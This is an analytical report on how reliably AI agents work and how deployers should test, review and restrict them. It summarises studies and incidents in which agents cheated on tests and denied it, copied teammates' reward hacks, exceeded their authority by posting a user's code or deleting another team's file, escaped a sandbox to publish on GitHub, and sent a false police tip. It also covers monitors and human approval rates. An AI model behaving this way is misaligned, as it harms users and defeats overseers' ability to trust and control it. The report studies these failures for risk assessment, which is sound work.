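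Showing that an agent is this reliable takes a lot of evidence. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For the shop, a failure might be any refund of the wrong amount, to the wrong person or against the returns policy. The conditions might be complaints in English about orders under $100. The evidence is a series of refunds that somebody has checked.

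Suppose the agent's true failure rate is *f* and each refund is independent of the others. The chance of *n* refunds in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *f* or higher at 95% confidence, the shop needs enough clean refunds to bring that chance below 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean refunds needed | Time at 500 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
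| 10% | 29 | Under two hours |
| 1% | 299 | Under a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 60 days |

Dividing 3 by a failure rate gives roughly the number of consecutive clean runs needed to rule out failure rates above it with 95% confidence. By the exact calculation, five clean runs out of five rule out only failure rates above 45%.

These numbers apply only if no failure occurs. With one wrong refund in the series, the shop needs 473 refunds to rule out a 1% failure rate. The shop also cannot keep adjusting the agent and restarting the test until one version passes. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 299 refunds without a failure. If the shop tries 14 versions with that failure rate, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes.

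Results are often not independent. If the shop runs the agent on 30 old complaints a hundred times each, it has 3,000 results but has learned about only 30 complaints. Real refunds can also go wrong together, for example when a supplier changes its product codes and the agent misreads every order from that supplier.

Correlated failures matter even more when agents check each other. If two checkers each miss one wrong refund in ten, and their misses are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so a second checker running on the same model may add little. In a chain of steps, correlation can instead improve the success rate. When errors cluster in a few runs, more runs finish without any, and the 37% figure is too low.

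The test cases also have to resemble the real work, unlike those in Summer Yue's small test inbox. A sample from a quiet week in February will contain few of the complaints about late gifts and missing receipts that arrive after Christmas. The formula also doesn't account for prompt injection, because attackers do not pick complaints at random.

Evidence of reliability also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend that whenever the deployer changes the model, prompt, tools or policy, it retest whatever the change could affect. If the developer updates the model behind the shop's agent every two months, 60 days of checking for a 0.01% failure rate will finish just as the tested model is replaced.

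The result also depends on whether the person checking the refunds notices the failures. If a clerk spots only half of the failures, 299 apparently clean refunds rule out a failure rate of 2%, but not 1%.

### How often agents cheat or exceed their authority

Agents can make failures harder to notice by cheating, which means passing a test without doing the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and audited every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others found the answers in the test system's files.

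Warning the models not to cheat, with a list of banned behaviours and a threat of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

Testers have to read the record of what an agent did, because they can't depend on it to admit cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) also recommends reading the record, because a correct final answer can hide careless handling of private data along the way. It advises scoring capability and safety separately. An agent may look safe only because it failed before opening a customer file whose contents it could have leaked.

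Agents can also complete a task honestly and still do something the user never allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, with 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user did not authorize.

In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it read an online forum but not post there. One agent posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply, then reported the correct fix. It would have passed a test that checked only the fix.

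The researchers ran four models on all 286 tasks, at two levels of reasoning and in three kinds of scaffolding, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. Rates for each combination of model, reasoning level and scaffolding ranged from 10.5%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The paper's conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them is too strong for everyday work. Every task in the test is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, each includes some pressure to overstep, and the test left the forbidden action technically possible. The shop's agent would probably do better on routine refunds, and a limit in its scaffolding would block some violations. The figure could also be too low for the tested tasks, because the researchers counted only the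 actions on their lists.

The comparisons between runs are more useful to a deployer than the overall rate:

- GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two kinds of scaffolding and 18.9% in the third, so the shop should test the exact combination it will use.
- More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one).
- In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted malicious text (17.6%). A test that covers only attacks will miss much of the problem.
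- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. But most of those that both overstepped and asked a question did not ask until after they had overstepped.

Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between how many tasks an agent completed and how often it exceeded its authority. This is further evidence against treating capability as a substitute for reliability, but it is weakened by how little the agents differed in capability. In 19 of the 24 combinations, they completed between 93% and 97% of tasks. Still, the rates at which these agents exceeded their authority covered the full range from 10.5% to 26.6%.

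The researchers repeated 30 tasks three times, using models newer than those in the Princeton study. Agents completed the task within their authority in an average of 75.7% of these runs, close to the 74.6% for the same tasks in the main test, but individual tasks could still have changed from success to failure between runs.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers more recent models. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

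OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

Small differences in this ranking mean little because the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the list is far too large to be due to chance.

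A model's rank on one test may not carry over to another. Gemini 3.8 Flash came last on Gray Swan's cheating test. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, it overstepped in about 20% of runs, which was close to the average. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, a commercial interest that buyers should know about.

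### Why teams of agents need their own tests

A shop might split the refund job among several agents, with one reading the complaint, another checking the policy and a third making the payment. Even if each agent passes its own test, the group can fail in ways that no single agent would.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how much to prioritize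 safety over cost.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's software caught about 16 fewer of the 28 patients with sepsis than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two most capable models, but 1 and 5 points for the two least capable.

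In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others lost between 12 and 17. The results therefore do not show that better models make worse teams. They do show that a deployer cannot predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or from a test of the same team on a different job.

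Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The agents kept to their assigned parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, and try to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

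Agents in a team can copy each other's misconduct, which testing each agent separately would miss because no agent would have a teammate to copy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen none.

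Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies on their teams of agents. Group chats and peer review between agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting it, with the power to change any part of the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

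The researchers tested only Anthropic models and chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, so other teams of agents may fall less far behind a single agent. The remedy also needs testing on each new job. On the news task, it worked for four of the five models, but teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent.

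## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or wait

A deployer can learn from tests roughly how often an agent fails, but then has to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable. The shoe shop can deploy its agent, restrict it to safer jobs, or wait for more evidence or a better model. Developers make the same choice for all their customers, and governments can make it for a whole country.

### The case for releasing early

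OpenAI defends early release as "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI now thinks such caution made sense only if powerful AI was going to arrive in one sudden jump, so that developers had to practise being cautious with systems that did not yet require it. If AI instead improves step by step, OpenAI argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from people using the current one.

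Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. In one case the model was supposed to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

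OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

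This is good evidence for letting a few closely watched people use a system, but weaker evidence for selling it to the public, because OpenAI learned all this without any customers using the system. Even the limited release had an effect OpenAI could not undo. Before it withdrew the GitHub post, participants in a public programming contest had seen the model's method, and several later record entries built on it. The method was useful and harmed nobody, but if a customer's private file had been posted instead, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

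Waiting also delays the benefits of AI. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience. The prospect of regulation can also discourage useful work. Gans cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

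Gradual release may also help institutions adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that gradual release gives people and policymakers time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write regulations. A bank that receives a few payment requests from agents this year can change its fraud checks before it receives millions. But this works only if institutions can keep up. The time horizon of leading models rose from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours in one year, and many laws take longer than a year to pass.

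Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the company's account for another reason. He thought it favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A developer applying that standard would treat a lack of evidence as permission to release, even if nobody had looked very hard. However, OpenAI expects that some future models may be too risky to release widely, and says it might limit those to trusted users or controlled settings.

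### The case for holding back

Learning from failures works best when someone can repair the damage, because lessons from an irreversible failure come too late to help the people it harmed. Lemkin recovered his database because Replit had a saved copy, but a deployer cannot count on recovering a payment to a stranger or undoing the leak of a medical record.

The people an agent affects may never have chosen to use one. The Philadelphia police did not agree to receive invented tips, nor did US visa officials agree to take part in Anthropic's tests. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI calls on society to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" (Euronews, 2026). This asks outsiders to do some of the adapting without giving them a say in the pace. Consent is central to the complaint of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry. In *The Case for Boycotting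 Generative AI* (2026), he accuses the leading developers of knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous that the public never agreed to.

A developer that waits six months loses customers to its rivals, but outsiders suffer part of the harm if its agent fails. Competition may therefore lead each developer to release earlier than it would if its rivals also had to wait. Bad publicity discourages early release, as OpenAI found after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but only when the public hears about the failure.

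Some testimony suggests that safety work has fallen behind. David Robinson, who had recently left the AI industry, told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI companies still operated too much like start-ups given the danger of their products. Robinson described himself as a writer, not a scientist, but he had seen the conditions in which safety work took place.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

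Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face rank agents by how much the model controls the program, and argue that nobody should build agents at the highest level. They collected claims about agents from surveys, case studies, product pages and news articles, and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how each benefit and harm would change as people gave up control.

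An agent that needs less guidance can save more time and do more kinds of work. But more autonomy also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security, and an early error can cause more errors in later steps.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the top of the scale different because agents there can write and run their own code without fixed limits. At lower levels, developers control what code an agent can run, so they can block it from, for example, contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent could find a way around that block or any other safeguard. The researchers see no clear benefit in full autonomy, and think that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

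In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and realised the alarm was false.

A defender of highly autonomous agents can reply that the paper defines full autonomy in two very different ways. Its scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level. By late 2026 that includes ordinary coding agents, whose benefits are obvious to the programmers who use them every day. Elsewhere the paper uses the term only for agents that go beyond predefined constraints. A ban on those is much easier to defend, but it would affect few products because hardly any business wants an agent without limits.

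The reply is convincing as long as the limits work. Developers usually try to contain a coding agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what its code can reach. OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox to publish on GitHub, so a developer may be wrong to think an agent is restricted. Mitchell and colleagues are right that permission to write code deserves special caution, though a deployer can either ban it or strengthen the containment.

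Their survey also shows only whether risks rise or fall, not by how much. Without failure rates, a deployer cannot use it to work out whether an extra degree of autonomy is worth the risk. The missile example is limited too, because the people who caught the false alarm could compare it with other warning systems, while a clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a refund has no independent evidence to check it against.

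### Marcus's call for a recall

On October 10, 2026, the day after Anthropic published its report on unintended actions, Marcus called for the US government to take some agents off the market until developers had fixed them. *We must recall open-ended AI agents* (Marcus, 2026) compares these agents to cars with defective brakes, which a manufacturer cannot keep selling while it looks for a repair.

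Marcus had asked for less six weeks earlier, in an interview with Brangham (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. He wanted rules requiring developers to monitor their agents and use the best available sandboxes, with criminal liability if their failure to do so caused harm. The number of incidents then rose. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a count by the news site Axios that covered OpenAI and other developers. After Anthropic disclosed failures similar to OpenAI's, Marcus concluded that the whole current generation of agents was at fault. He dismissed the White House's demand for incident reports, comparing it to asking criminals to list their crimes every month.

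A recall removes products from customers, but most of the failures that prompted the proposal happened outside customer use. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, notes that Anthropic's agents interfered with the sites during testing. A recall would not have stopped the false police tip or the visa applications, but restrictions on testing like those Anthropic has since adopted would have.

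The comparison with brakes is also weaker than it looks, because a regulator can measure a car's stopping distance and end the recall once the repaired car passes. Marcus proposes no test for a repaired agent, and without one a temporary recall could last indefinitely. The Axios count is not a failure rate. Axios also reported that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, although Marcus reasonably asks about the others.

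A recall would also need a definition of "open-ended". The definition would surely cover the always-on agents described in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each of which has its own computer and pursues its user's goals across connected apps. It would presumably not cover the shoe shop's agent, which has four tools. A coding agent that reads documentation online is harder to classify.

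Marcus could answer that a regulator should act on failures in testing, because developers sell many of the same models to customers who are less able to monitor them. Customers are exposed to failures too, since Operator made an unwanted purchase and Replit's agent deleted a database. But Hsu and Arnesen found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so test failures may exaggerate the danger to customers.

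A narrower restriction would achieve much of what Marcus wants with less disruption. Agents could still read the open web but could no longer submit forms, post messages or make payments there until they passed a stated test. Developers would have to apply the same rule to their own experiments. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model was a small recall, and it was easy because no customers depended on the model yet.

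### Two economic models of when to adopt

Marcus wants agents off the market while developers fix them. OpenAI thinks developers learn what to fix by watching people use the agents. Two economic models reach opposite conclusions largely because they differ on this point.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to be seriously harmful. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. For each industry, adoption makes sense when

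G > μ × λ × η × K

where *G* is the yearly gain from switching now, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the harm would emerge if so. The last two terms are *η*, the probability of being unable to switch back, and *K*, the total future loss from being stuck.

In their main example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so by their formula *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40. Industries adopt the new technology as the risk falls, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

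If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the best adoption path takes almost 60 years. In this model, faster improvement slows adoption when the potential harm exceeds the value of what the technology produces. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses relatively little. If the harm is smaller than the value produced, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

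These timescales are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, and they call the right values hugely uncertain. Their conclusion about companies depends less on the exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage it causes will adopt too early, and the industries that adopt first may be the most dangerous. Their example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. They suggest keeping the new technology out of the riskiest industries until it has a safer record.

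Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same speed however many industries adopt the technology. They do so for simplicity, and because people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology, so firms are more likely to find a flaw as more of them adopt it.

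A small example in the style of Gans's model shows how much this matters. Suppose a regulator decides how widely firms may use a new kind of agent over two years. Full use brings benefits of $1 million a year, but there is a 35% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw, which would do $3 million of damage a year. Full use therefore loses $50,000 a year on average, so a regulator who could learn nothing more about the agent would forbid it.

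If learning requires use, the chance of finding an existing flaw in the first year equals the share of firms that use the agent. If learning comes from a laboratory, assume the chance is 50% regardless of use. In the second year, the regulator allows full use if no flaw has appeared and the odds are now favourable. If a flaw has appeared, the regulator withdraws the agent where that is possible. The average results over both years, without discounting, are:

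| Use in the first year | Learning requires use, reversible | Learning requires use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | +$300,000 |
| Half | +$275,000 | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Full | +$600,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

When only use can reveal whether the flaw exists and firms can switch back, using the agent in every firm is best because the regulator can act on what is learned. This holds even though full use loses money on average in the first year. Full use is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is below 50%, compared with 33% if nothing could be learned from use. (The general formula in Gans's 2024 draft would put the limit at 100%, because it has a minus sign where the derivation requires a plus.) When firms can't switch back, using the agent in about half of them is best. When a laboratory can find the flaw, waiting a year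 is best.

AI agents fit neither assumption exactly. OpenAI's tests missed failures that appeared in use, which supports Gans. But OpenAI found them through limited internal use, and in Gans's model such a small trial would reveal very little. Anthropic's agents filed visa applications and sent a police tip with no customer involved. Gans's model also assumes that full use will certainly reveal a flaw by the end of the first period, but Anthropic took 72 days to find a single false tip in its own records.

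The evidence from agents therefore favours small, closely monitored trials over both rapid adoption and waiting for laboratory results. Other economists have proposed similar policies. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) would have a regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox experiment, then use the results to release or withdraw the system. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* favours small-scale experiments that reveal harms early enough to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that trying a technology in a few industries might speed up learning, but leave the question to future work.

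### Working out a single decision

A business with one agent doing one job can start with a simpler calculation. Suppose a completed task is worth $5 on average, the agent fails 2% of the time, and each failure costs $400. Failures then cost an average of $8 per task, so running the agent unsupervised loses about $3 per task on average.

Now suppose a person reviews every task before it takes effect, at a cost of $2. The average net gain per task is

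net gain = v − c − f × (1 − r) × L

where *v* is the value of the task, *c* is the cost of review, *f* is the failure rate, *r* is the share of failures that the reviewer catches, and *L* is the cost of a failure that gets through.

| Arrangement | Value of task | Cost of review | Average cost of failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $5.00 | $0 | $8.00 | −$3.00 |
| Review catches 70% | $5.00 | $2.00 | $2.40 | +$0.60 |
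| Review catches 20% | $5.00 | $2.00 | $6.40 | −$3.40 |

Review saves more than it costs only if *r* is above *c*/(*f* × *L*), which is 25% in this example. Below that, the business would lose less money without review. Deploying the agent with review makes money only if *r* is above 62.5%. Between those two figures, review reduces the loss, but the business should still not deploy the agent. Before relying on a reviewer, the business needs evidence of how many failures that reviewer catches.

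Without review, the agent breaks even when its failure rate is *v*/*L*, or 1.25%. By the method used earlier for refunds, ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take 239 tasks in a row without a failure. If the true rate is 2%, running those tasks unsupervised would lose about $717 on average. A business might reasonably pay that much to find out whether the agent is reliable enough to run without review, which is Gans's argument on a small scale, provided that no single failure could do serious damage.

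The formula compares deployment with doing nothing, but somebody is usually doing the job already. If a clerk working alone produces a net gain of $1 per task, after wages and mistakes, the reviewed agent's $0.60 is worse than keeping the clerk. The formula also treats a caught failure as free, although somebody may have to redo the task, and it leaves out good actions that a reviewer wrongly rejects.

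Rare disasters are a more serious omission. Suppose one task in 100,000 causes a loss of $1 million. That adds $10 to the average cost of an unreviewed task, or $3 if a reviewer catches 70% of such cases, which exceeds the $0.60 gain. Yet the business has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without seeing the problem once. Even a favourable average does little to protect a small firm that a single $1 million loss would bankrupt.

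The $400 also includes only what the business pays. If each failure that gets past the reviewer costs outsiders another $150, the average harm to them is $0.90 per task. The business still makes $0.60 per task, but the business and outsiders together lose $0.30. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the same problem across a whole economy. To avoid it, a business has to include other people's losses in *L* even when it doesn't have to pay for them.

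## What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

A deployer who pays someone to review an agent's work needs to know what share of the failures that person will catch. In the example above, deploying with review made money only if the share exceeded 62.5%. A company can't measure this share from ordinary product data, which shows how often users approve actions but not which of those actions were wrong. Researchers have to plant errors, or use cases where they already know the agent failed, and see whether people notice.

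### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

At the start of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares newer and more experienced users, all of whom had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

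More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt because they can refuse an action at the prompt, but those who let the agent run have to watch it and step in. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and stressed that experienced users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. More than 90% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption.

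Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching errors. When Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

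Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. Nearly all of this use is software engineering, where people can test the output before releasing it. The data show that supervision changes with experience, but not whether it improves, because nobody recorded the errors that users missed.

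A clear disadvantage of watching an agent is that a person can interrupt it only after it has begun to act. Summer Yue saw OpenClaw deleting her email and still lost more than 200 messages. Irreversible actions like these may be a small share of what agents do. Claude rated nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, though some may have been tests.

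### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, and concludes that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

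The approval rate alone does not support that conclusion. Suppose a share *f* of the commands are harmful. The reviewer catches a share *r* of those and wrongly refuses a share *w* of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then

A = (1 − f)(1 − w) + f(1 − r)

If 3% of commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of commands at random, without reading them, also approves 97% but catches only 3% of the harmful ones. When harmful commands are rarer, the best and worst reviewers are even harder to tell apart by approval rate. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% and someone who never refuses approves 100%.

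The 39% figure for plans is more informative because it shows that users push back when they find something to disagree with in a request. But people reject plans for many harmless reasons, such as preferring another design, so this figure is not a detection rate either.

Users' settings are better evidence that they avoid reviewing actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. About 48% of active users of the command-line version have written a standing rule that lets the agent run any command, or nearly any, without approval. Some of them may work in a sandbox where little can go wrong, but they still aren't approving each command before it runs.

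### Four experiments with known errors

For its August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which 36 people who knew some Python built six short functions with a coding agent. The researchers set up the agent to make a hidden mistake in two of the functions and an obvious one in two others.

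In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had used the web to answer questions correctly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

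| Experiment | What people reviewed | Known errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands a coding agent wanted to run | One dangerous command per tester | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that had passed basic checks | 71 hidden defects | 39% found and fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished answers, with a record of the agent's steps | 24 wrong answers per interface | 54% |
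| Yan | Single actions, described in plain language | 7 unrequested actions per person | 60% when approving every action |

The experiments differ in too many ways to average these rates. How common the errors were matters particularly to a deployer. Half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin's experiment were wrong, and so was the agent's first attempt at two-thirds of Dissanayake's tasks. Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, caught the smallest share. Errors in real work may be rarer still, so the higher rates probably overstate the share that reviewers would catch there.

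Anthropic's testers had less at stake than real users, because the code was not their own and a bad approval had no consequences for them. The company was also arguing for its own product, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users might well be more careful with their own files, but even if they caught twice as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss nearly three-quarters of them.

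The testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The drop fits *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending that person too many actions can make an agent less safe.

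The 60% in Yan's experiment is probably too low as a measure of harm prevented, because an unrequested action can be welcome. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. They also let through 94% of the actions the task required, so they were clearly telling the two apart. Each prompt described one everyday action in plain words, including the amount or recipient, which is much easier to judge than a line of code.

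### Where a review goes wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to each of the 71 hidden defects. In 65 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests. In 40, the participant examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more in other ways.

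One task shows why general checking fails. The agent had to write code that totalled a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work could easily miss the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should be zero. The shoe shop's clerk faces the same difficulty, because comparing the proposed refund with the price of the boots will not reveal that the customer has already been refunded for that pair.

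Participants were usually confident even when they had missed something, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating. A deployer learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though part of that gap is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

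More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure that the researchers had compiled from Reddit posts. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions and don't measure what users actually notice. If the users are right, an average catch rate overstates the value of review, because the failures that reviewers miss tend to be the most severe.

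### What a better interface changes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues began with an existing agent that lists every step it takes. In one task, 12 people used it to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the users noticed. People found the long list of steps tiring to read.

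The researchers then tested three kinds of summary with 12 participants, most of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each design came with different questions, only two of which had wrong answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

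In the final experiment, shown in the table, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and compared this version with the original display. The share of correct judgments rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting more of the right answers.

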